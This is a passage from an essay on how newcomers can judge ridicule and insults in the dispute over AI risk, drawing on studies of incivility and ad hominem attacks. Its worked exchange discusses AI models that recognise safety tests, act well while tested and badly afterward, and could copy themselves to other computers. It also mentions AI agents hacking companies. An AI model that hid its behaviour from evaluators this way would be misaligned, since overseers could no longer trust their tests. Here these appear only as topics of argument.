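Habernal and colleagues studied a much larger collection, about two million posts from Change My View, including comments that moderators had deleted for rudeness. Only 0.2 percent of the posts were personal attacks. In the 400 attacks they examined closely, about a third of the offending passages were vulgar insults and 6.5 percent were ridicule or sarcasm. In threads with a single attack, the attack was the last comment 48.6 percent of the time, which seems to support the idea that people attack when they run out of arguments.

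There are other explanations for that figure. In a thread of two or three comments, a randomly placed attack would come last a third to half of the time. An attack may also end a discussion because the other person walks away or a moderator deletes it. About 66 percent of the attackers had not previously taken part in the thread, and only 11 percent had written an ordinary argument there. Most of them therefore can't have run out of arguments during the discussion, though they may have had none to begin with.

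The researchers also trained a program to read the three comments before the end of an exchange and predict whether the next one would be an attack or would change someone's mind. It was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It relied on swearing and sarcasm, but also on complaints that the other person had committed a fallacy, offered no evidence or failed to read earlier comments. These complaints could fit the popular belief that ridicule indicates a weak argument, if the person who lacked evidence lashed out when challenged. But the attack could also have come from the person who kept asking for evidence and eventually lost patience. The program can't distinguish these cases, which have opposite implications for who had the better argument.

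Rossini came closest to asking whether rude people give reasons. She sampled 12,330 comments from Facebook and the news sites on 157 political stories that a large Brazilian portal had shared in 2015. Two coders noted whether each comment was uncivil and whether it explained or elaborated its opinion. Nearly 38 percent were uncivil. People were about 61 percent more likely to be uncivil when they justified their opinions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ridicule indicated a weak argument. Length may explain part of the link, since a long comment has more room for both a reason and an insult.

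If 35 percent of comments without a reason were uncivil, and a reason raised the odds of incivility by 61 percent, then about 46 percent of comments with a reason would be uncivil. The likelihood ratio for "no reason" would be 35/46, or about 0.76. A novice who started at even odds and saw only that a comment was rude should think it 43 percent likely that the comment lacked a reason.

But Rossini's coders did not judge whether the reasons were good, so a rude comment with a terrible reason counted as justified. Rossini also found that incivility was about 39 percent less likely in direct replies to other commenters than in comments addressed to a story or a crowd, which suggests that much of the abuse was not an attempt to win an exchange.

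A better test would use her definition of incivility as a matter of tone, by which a comment is uncivil if removing a vulgar word or an insult would make it civil without changing its substance. Researchers could remove the insults from a few hundred comments about AI, mix the edited comments with others that were originally polite, and ask people who know the subject to grade the reasoning. If the edited comments scored much lower, ridicule would be a more useful warning sign than the invented figures suggest.

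### Ridiculed claims and how they turned out

Another way to judge ridicule is to look at past cases and see whether the people who laughed were right. Wegener, who proposed continental drift, is the usual example of someone the experts laughed at who turned out to be right. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Continental Drift Was Considered Pseudoscience*, a paleontologist called his theory "Germanic pseudo-science", and another American critic objected that he was a stranger to the facts of geology. But the second critic also cut out model continents to show how badly they fit together, which gave listeners something to check. *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, a page from India's ocean information service, INCOIS, quotes the geologist R. T. Chamberlin, who called the hypothesis "foot-loose" and complained that it was less bound by awkward facts than its rivals. Chamberlin's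 insult came with a serious objection, since a theory that can accommodate any fact doesn't explain the facts we have.

Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation or the pull of the tides might move the continents, and Discover Magazine's *Continental Drift* accepts that his critics were right to find this unconvincing. They could therefore mock him and have a strong argument against his explanation, yet still be wrong that the continents stayed put. The overall strength of their case is still disputed. *American Intransigence* (2007) rejects the view of many historians that the papers against Wegener at the 1926 meeting justified dismissing drift altogether.

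In 1920 *The New York Times* mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for thinking that a rocket could work in space, and said he lacked knowledge taught every day in high schools. It argued that a rocket in a vacuum has nothing to push against. In fact a rocket moves forward by throwing its exhaust backward, and air only slows it down. The newspaper published a correction in 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. But because it had given its reason, any reader who understood Newton's laws could have found the mistake in 1920.

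People who ridicule a prediction have often been right. In 2011 the American radio preacher Harold Camping announced that Judgment Day would come on May 21. Many people laughed, and the day passed normally. He then predicted that the world would end in October, and it did not.

Jokes about AI forecasts have sometimes proved right and sometimes wrong. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and the people who laughed at him were right. Altman's joke about deep learning skeptics has also held up, because models went on to do many of the things the skeptics had doubted. But Ali Alkhatib's joke about testing models for dangerous skills looks worse now that AI agents have hacked real companies.

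*AI 2027*, which Pinker mocks, has not yet been proved right or wrong, but parts of it will be easy to check. In its scenario, the Dow Jones index passes one million before the machines turn on people. Pinker notes that this is about 20 times the index's current level. To get there by mid-2030, the index would have to double about every ten months. An investor could track that without having an opinion on whether machines can be dangerous.

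We cannot tell from such stories how often mockers are right, because the remembered cases are a biased sample. Suppose that people ridiculed 1,000 new claims over a century, and 20 were true. Writers later celebrate 15 of the true claims as stories of vindicated genius, but remember only 10 of the 980 false ones, because false claims usually make dull stories. Then 60 percent of the 25 remembered claims were true, compared with 2 percent of all the ridiculed claims. Someone who knows the stories of Wegener and Goddard could easily conclude that most claims experts ridicule are true.

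A skeptic's list of failed doomsday predictions is a biased sample too, because it leaves out ridiculed warnings that later came true. Ridicule can also keep true claims out of the record by discouraging research. Discover Magazine reports that it scared away most researchers who might have pursued continental drift. Geologists eventually gathered enough evidence to establish the theory, but nobody knows how many other correct ideas never recovered from ridicule.

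To avoid these biases, researchers would have to choose the claims before they knew the outcomes. They could collect every dated forecast about AI that appeared in certain publications in 2026, record which ones drew ridicule, and check several years later whether those were wrong more often than the rest. Even then, they would learn how well ridicule predicts ordinary errors about technology, but not errors about extinction.

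### Insults in the AI dispute

Disputes over AI risk can be compared by the claim in each insult, the reason given with it and the reply.

| Insult | Claim it contained | Reason given | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doomer" (Sacks) | Fears about AI have proved wrong | Five companies are competing closely, so no single AI dominates | Amodei rejected the label, not this reason |
| "Denier" (Futrelle) | Skeptics ignore evidence of danger | AI agents hacked several companies in 2026 | Some people blamed a defective model |
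| "Cult" (Andreessen) | Fear of AI resembles the beliefs of doomsday sects | AI isn't alive, and people control it | Critics named independent experts who share the fear |
| "TESCREAL" (Gebru and Torres) | Seven linked movements drive the race to build AGI | Shared founders, members and donors | Brennan and Hughes disputed the grouping |
| "Stochastic parrot" (Bender and colleagues) | Language models produce text without meaning | They learn the form of language and not what it refers to | Altman joked; researchers tested the models |
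| "so r u" (Altman) | People are parrots too | None | Bender said people mean what they say |
| "Psy op" (Musk) | Donors planned the publicity for Coxon | Thayer cited fast reposts and shared funding | Coxon denied working with a third party; Johnston accused the accusers |
| A story imposed by the AI industry (Ball) | Talk of extinction serves the companies | Building AI doesn't make someone an expert on its effects | Alexander replied to similar charges |
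| "Preposterous" (Pinker) | AI doom scenarios are not credible | They pile up doubtful assumptions | Alexander wrote an open letter |
| "Stubborn" (Alexander) | Pinker won't learn from his mistakes | His doubts about AI progress kept failing | Pinker wrote a long essay |

Nine of these ten insults came with some kind of reason, from the speaker or an ally. That share may not hold across the whole dispute, because the famous insults come mostly from essays, papers and long threads, whose authors had room to explain themselves. Musk's remark that Zuckerberg had a limited understanding of AI came without a reason, and so did many of the jokes about *AI 2027*.

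Reasons also get lost as an insult spreads. Sacks offered an argument about competition when he wrote that doomer narratives were wrong, but the name of the X account "Doomers are dumb" gave only the conclusion. When a novice sees "parrot" or "cult" in a post, the word may come from a long paper, and the person repeating it may not know the reason behind it. A post that omits the reason is not evidence that the original author lacked one.

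Some replies to ridicule addressed the claim, while others addressed only the label or returned the insult. In Coxon's case, the most important response came from his former employer. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo, and then published a plan to keep building AI. His response gives little support to the jokes that treated Coxon as a crank, but both men could still be wrong.

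Alexander answers the charge of a corporate plot by citing surveys and the leaders' early warnings, but he also ridicules it, saying that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". That claim needs a reason too, such as the harm a company could do to itself by telling customers and regulators that its product might kill them.

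## How a newcomer should weigh ridicule against substantive replies

A listener who knows that ridicule is weak evidence may still be swayed by it. Researchers have tested how insults affect readers, mostly in disputes over medicine, food and new materials. An attack can lower readers' belief in the target's claim or their trust in the attacker, and the effect seems to depend on the kind of attack.

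### Attacks that lower belief in a claim

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) tested six kinds of attack with 439 college students and then with 199 American adults. Each participant read 24 scientific claims, half of which were included to disguise the study's purpose. In one of the others, an invented Dr. Martinez said that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. The researchers chose obscure claims so that nobody would already have a firm opinion about them.

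Some claims appeared alone and others came with an attack. Participants rated their attitude to the truth of each claim on a six-point scale. The table shows by how many points, on average, an attack lowered a claim's rating. The figure in brackets is Cohen's *d*, which is the change divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings varied. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

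| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier paper | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
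| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

The first four attacks all lowered belief, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. The last two had no clear effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the study to lower belief more than criticism of the scientist's motives, but readers reacted about as strongly to a consulting fee as to a missing control group.

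Those readers had some reason to care about the fee, since they had only Dr. Martinez's word to go on. But the fee should count for less than the lack of a comparison group, because a paid consultant can still run a sound study, while a study that looks only at foot powder users is hardly evidence about cancer.

Barnes and colleagues suggest that attacks on competence failed because people care more about a scientist's integrity than about ability. Another possible explanation is that readers were responding to how well each charge was supported. As worded, the charge of faking data came from an official ethics investigation, while the charge of sloppiness was only what many colleagues felt.

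If people judge AI researchers as the experiment's participants judged scientists, the claim that Jacob Coxon took part in a "psy op" probably did more to discredit his warning than the remarks about his short time at Anthropic. But the experiment may exaggerate the effect, because its participants read each accusation stated as fact and never heard the scientist's side, while Coxon could deny that he was working with anyone.

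### Attacks that lower trust in the attacker

Rude language mostly damages the credibility of the person who uses it. *Hot topics in science communication* (König and Jucks, 2019) compared neutral phrases, such as "a series of methodological mistakes", with aggressive ones, such as "a series of really dumb methodological mistakes", in debates about health research. Readers trusted the aggressive speakers less and found their information less credible, even though both versions made the same criticism.

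*Keep Calm in Heated Debates* found a similar loss of trust. In the study, 222 trainee teachers read a newspaper article in which two experts argued about a fictional program for teaching vocabulary. Those who read an uncivil version thought the experts less knowledgeable, less honest and less well-meaning than those who read a neutral version did, but both groups thought the findings would be equally useful in the classroom.

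Schmid and Werner (2023) ran the largest experiments on the question, reported in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*. They showed 3,226 American adults an invented social media discussion about either a vaccine or genetically modified food. One person spread misinformation and, in most versions, another rebutted it. The researchers made some comments hostile by adding swear words, insults and capital letters.

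A neutral rebuttal improved readers' attitudes to the vaccine or the food by 0.53 standard deviations compared with no reply, and a hostile rebuttal improved them by 0.39. Rudeness slightly weakened the rebuttal, but a rude answer was still much better than none. The misinformation was also about as persuasive when its author was rude. Hostility had a larger effect on how competent the comments seemed, lowering that rating by 0.80 standard deviations for the defender of science and by 0.95 for the person spreading misinformation.

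Schmid and Werner added insults to complete arguments, so their results apply to someone like Steven Pinker, who both mocks and argues. The results do not show what happens when an insult replaces an argument.

Insults, even from strangers, can also affect what people think of the subject under discussion. In *The "Nasty Effect"*, the communication researchers Ashley Anderson, Dominique Brossard and colleagues (2014) gave more than 1,000 Americans a balanced news story about nanosilver, a material made of tiny silver particles. Half of them saw it with rude comments from other readers. The rude comments pushed readers' opinions of the risk further apart, depending on how religious the readers were and whether they already supported the technology. In the University of Wisconsin's *The 'nasty effect,' and why Donald Trump supporters mistrust the media*, Brossard and a co-author wrote that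 rude comments often changed how people interpreted the story itself. Brossard called the insults "quite tame" in an interview, WFDD's *Nasty effect how comments color comprehension*.

A remark such as "you must be dumb" contains no information about silver, so it should not have changed readers' opinions of the risk. People who know little about a technology may fall back on their existing values when a discussion turns hostile. The same could easily happen to a novice reading the comments under an article about AI.

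Researchers do not seem to have tested words such as "doomer" and "denier" in this way. The closest recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), tests descriptions of machines. Participants give their opinions of AI before and after reading articles that describe a language model or a recommendation system in either human-like or plain terms. Another group reads articles about severe risks to society. Field gave each AI expert one of four passages, including a summary of the risks by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, to see whether their reactions differed. Neither study tests whether readers judge an argument differently when they learn that it came from a "doomer".

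Until someone runs that experiment, the existing results suggest that newcomers should guard against calm accusations at least as carefully as against insults. A commentator who calls Coxon a "doomlord" may mainly harm their own reputation, while one who calmly claims that someone is secretly paying him could make readers doubt everything he said, including the parts other people have confirmed.

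### A procedure for hostile remarks

A novice can take each hostile remark through the same five steps:

1. Restate the remark without the insult.
2. See whether a reason remains.
3. Find the other side's best-known answer to that reason.
4. Check whether the speaker has met that answer.
5. Apply the same test to the side one already favors.

Restating a remark means replacing its loaded words with plain ones. "The doomers want to outlaw math" might become "some people who fear AI want legal limits on training very large models". The plain version is easier to defend and to question, and it shows how much of the original was exaggeration. The restatement should also leave out compliments such as "my brilliant colleague", since they are no more of an argument than insults are.

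Some insults are hard to recognize because they look like fair questions. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes research on personal attacks disguised as challenges to someone's authority, which the researchers expected people to find less unreasonable than open attacks. Suppose a woman says that AI models are improving quickly and points to published test results, and a critic asks what a history graduate could know about computers. The question would be fair if she had asked people to take her word for it, but she cited test results. Her degree has no bearing on them, so the critic has given no reason to doubt her claim.

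If a reason does remain, the novice should look for the other side's best-known answer, preferably in the words of someone who believes it, because whoever happens to be in the room may be a poor debater. A listener who relied on Jerry Kaplan's description of the fear of AI, for example, would not learn what most proponents argue.

A speaker addresses an answer by giving a reason against it. The reason need not be good at this stage, but repeating the original claim or changing the subject is not enough. Silence is harder to judge. The speaker may have replied earlier, so a quick search is worthwhile. People also fall silent because of abuse. Schmid and Werner cite evidence that scientists who received more personal attacks during the COVID-19 pandemic felt less ready to speak in public. If insults drive one side out of a discussion, the other side's arguments will go unanswered whether or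 not they are good.

The last step is the hardest, because a joke about one's opponents tends to seem fair. One way to check is to swap the names. Someone who enjoyed Sam Altman's post about mediocre skeptics can imagine a skeptic posting the same sentence about mediocre AI executives, and if that seems unfair, the original was unfair too.

### A worked exchange

Suppose Nadia, a proponent, and Tom, a skeptic, are discussing whether safety tests would expose a dangerous AI before its makers release it. Only Nadia is courteous throughout.

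Nadia speaks first. She thanks the host and says that an AI could behave well during tests and badly afterward, so passing the tests doesn't show that it is safe. Apart from the thanks, everything she said is a reason, and Tom should answer it.

Tom tells Nadia to spare everyone the ghost stories. He adds that an AI could only do what she describes if it knew when it was in a test, and nobody tells it. A newcomer can ignore the remark about ghost stories, but the rest is a direct reply, and Nadia now has to explain how an AI could recognize a test without being told.

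Nadia replies that she has enormous respect for Tom, that these are difficult questions, and that everyone should be humble when the stakes are so high. Once the novice removes the compliment, the only claim left is that the stakes are high, which is true but has nothing to do with whether an AI can recognize a test. Nadia doesn't give her side's well-known answer, which is that models often notice when they are being tested. Coxon called this a daily fact of working with them.

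Tom tells Nadia that humility isn't an argument and offers to do her homework. He then admits that models sometimes guess they are in a test, which corrects his earlier remark and supplies the answer Nadia left out. He also gives a reason against that answer. Because models can guess, he says, engineers also give them old requests from real users, which look real because they are.

| After this remark | Ahead on manners | Ahead on the procedure |
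|---|---|---|
| Nadia's argument about tests | Nadia | Nadia, who has given a reason |
| Tom's "ghost stories" | Nadia | Tom, until she answers |
| Nadia's call for humility | Nadia | Tom, because she didn't answer |
| Tom's "homework" | Nadia | Tom, who also met her side's best-known answer |

Someone who judged by manners would have preferred Nadia throughout and missed the change. But her poor performance doesn't show that proponents have run out of answers. A better-prepared proponent could say that ordinary requests rarely give an AI the chance to do serious harm, such as copying itself to other computers. To find out what it would do with such a chance, engineers have to stage one, and something about the staging may reveal that it is a test. A newcomer who finds this reply should withdraw most of the credit given to Tom's side, but still credit Tom for how he argued.

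The result would also have been different if Nadia had lost her temper and told Tom that models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, and that he should read the research before sneering. That reply would have been ruder than her speech about humility but much more useful. She would have had the better argument until Tom explained how engineers deal with the problem.

### Why politeness is weak evidence too

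Good manners help a speaker get away with remarks like Nadia's speech about humility. Goldman warns against mistaking polish for knowledge, and he cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argued in 1998 that an expert's demeanor is an especially bad guide where people will pay well for it. Brewer had in mind the sophists, who taught rhetoric for money in ancient Greece, and modern courts, where each side hires its own expert witnesses.

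The AI dispute has such a market, with publicists and paid video makers on both sides. A novice who rewards composure will partly reward whoever can afford the training. Politeness also depends on a person's job, regardless of which side is right. An AI company's spokesperson would get into trouble for calling a critic an idiot, whereas Emily Bender and Alex Hanna built a podcast on jeering.

Tone is also a poor guide to whether an argument is good. In Schmid and Werner's experiments, a reader who rated both speakers lower for rudeness would have learned very little about which one to believe.

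Friendliness doesn't reliably win trust either. In *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility*, people who read health advice on an internet forum found the writer more manipulative and less sincere when the post used positive rather than neutral language. Whether the writer was a scientist or a lobbyist made no clear difference, even though a writer's profession bears on their motives. Readers may have missed it, since the post mentioned it in only one sentence.

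*How to Communicate Science* (Sauerland, 2024), a review of 171 publications, recommends neutral language to people who write about science for the public. The advice is sensible, but it makes tone less useful to readers, because if everyone learns to sound neutral, a neutral tone will no longer distinguish careful experts from those who have only followed the advice.

A somewhat better sign is whether a speaker gives the arguments against their own view. In *Conflicting evidence or conflicting opinions*, readers trusted two experts more when each presented points for and against a position than when each defended one side. Unlike politeness, stating an opponent's case requires some knowledge of it. A coached speaker can still choose a weak objection to concede, so a newcomer should check whether the other side considers it their strongest.

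### Conduct compared with other evidence

Answering critics is only one reason to trust someone. If independent experts overwhelmingly agree on a question, their agreement should count for more than how one of them performs in an argument. For example, a climate scientist's poor performance on television doesn't weaken the evidence that the planet is warming. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

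There is no such agreement about AI catastrophe, so the order changes. A reasonable ranking for this dispute, from most to least useful, is as follows.

| Evidence | What it can tell a novice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Whose forecasts of AI's abilities to trust | Says little about extinction |
| Conduct | Which arguments have met the known objections | Coached speakers can imitate it |
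| Agreement | That informed people take each side seriously | Experts are divided and influence each other |
| Interests | Whose unsupported word to discount | Nearly everyone has some |
| Tone | Very little | Depends on training, job and temper |

Track record comes first because it is hard to fake. A publicist can improve how someone answers questions today but can't change what that person predicted in 2022. Some results are also easy for anyone to see. Levy, who is generally pessimistic about novices, says he has little hope of understanding how a language model works but can easily tell when ChatGPT is producing nonsense. He could check a forecast that ChatGPT would soon stop producing it.

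Conduct ranks above agreement only because the experts disagree. A novice can also examine conduct now, even when the claims are about the distant future and have no track record.

Interests rank low because they are so common on both sides. They matter most when a speaker asks for trust without giving a reason, as Dr. Martinez in effect did.

### Can novices apply the test?

To follow the procedure, a novice must judge whether one remark answers another. Levy argues that making this judgment, like applying Goldman's other criteria, requires expertise that novices lack.

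He begins with dialectical superiority. In a long-running dispute, both sides have practiced their answers, and a paid advocate can sound as convincing as a scientist. Tom's point about real users' requests seems to answer Nadia's argument, but only someone who knows how engineers test AI could tell whether it does.

Agreement among experts is useful only if they are sufficiently independent, and Levy thinks outsiders can't judge that either. Scientists have to rely on each other. For example, a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and rejects some lines of research because colleagues have given them up. The healthy amount of reliance varies from field to field. When a critic says AI safety researchers merely copy each other, a novice would need to know the field to tell ordinary reliance from groupthink.

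Experts also dispute track records. Levy's example is the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. Researchers have linked it to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, but other research indicates that deaths from all causes tend to fall during a recession. If experts can't agree on how many people a past event killed, a novice will struggle to say who predicted it correctly. As for interests, climate skeptics point out that climate scientists depend on grants. Levy thinks it takes expertise to see why a research grant distorts judgment less than oil money does.

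He compares the novice to an expert who judges questions outside their own field. We distrust a virologist who makes claims about the economic costs of a lockdown. Someone trained in neither subject is hardly better placed to decide between the virologist and an economist.

Levy accepts that people use Goldman's criteria, but thinks they use them to extend trust they already have. A viewer of Fox News and a reader of *The New York Times* both take an expert's credentials from a caption or an introduction, and both behave reasonably given whom they trust. If one of them trusts the wrong source, checking more credentials won't help, because they will look in the same places. Levy would rather improve those places, so that reliable sources are easier to recognize. He points out that when trade grew too large for buyers to know every seller, societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges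 and government rules.

A more practical objection is that schools rarely teach people how to apply Elizabeth Anderson's criteria, though she believes an ordinary education and access to the Web are enough. To apply them, laypeople must find out whether a scientist has faked data, refused to share it or avoided peer review, and read surveys of the literature for signs of a consensus. A new question may have no such surveys.

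A dispute in Ghana shows how badly the criteria can fit a real emergency. During the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2014, the country's Food and Drugs Authority approved trials of two vaccines. The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, whose members include eminent scientists, objected that one of the trials was unsafe. The authority had the more relevant job, but the academy had members who understood clinical trials. Because both spoke as institutions, the public couldn't compare the qualifications of individual scientists. Most people heard about the dispute from radio, television and newspapers, along with a rumor that the trials were meant to spread Ebola. Parliament suspended the trials and approved them five months later, but they never took place.

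Experts could make it easier for the public to judge them by stating their qualifications, past results and financial interests, saying whether other experts agree, and explaining where to check. Since a dishonest expert could lie about all of this, journalists would have to verify it. When a company or campaign group issues a warning or denial about AI risk, it could also name the people behind the statement and link to the strongest criticism of it.

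Levy's objection is strongest against the fourth step of the procedure. When both speakers are well prepared, each will always have a reply, and a novice often can't tell a sound reply from one that only sounds impressive. The procedure then doesn't produce a winner, and a novice who declares one is probably responding to how polished that speaker sounds.

The earlier steps need much less knowledge. Anyone who speaks the language can see that "ghost stories" is not a reason and that a call for humility doesn't explain how a machine could recognize a test. Levy's argument is about choosing between apparent experts, which is a bigger task than deciding that an insult should not change one's mind. He also grants that reminders to check things like credentials and financial interests are sometimes useful.

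His own advice, to trust well, doesn't settle the dispute over AI risk either. Universities, scientific prizes and respected newspapers all give a novice reason to trust both Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who disagree completely. The novice therefore has no single trusted side to follow and still has to weigh the arguments.

The novice can keep each change of mind in proportion to what they were able to check. The label "Doomlord" should not change their view at all. Nadia's failure to answer should lower her own credibility somewhat, but her side's very little. Tom's last reply justifies a small, provisional shift in his favor, and the novice should also ask someone who tests AI systems whether engineers can stage a dangerous opportunity that a model won't recognize as a test.
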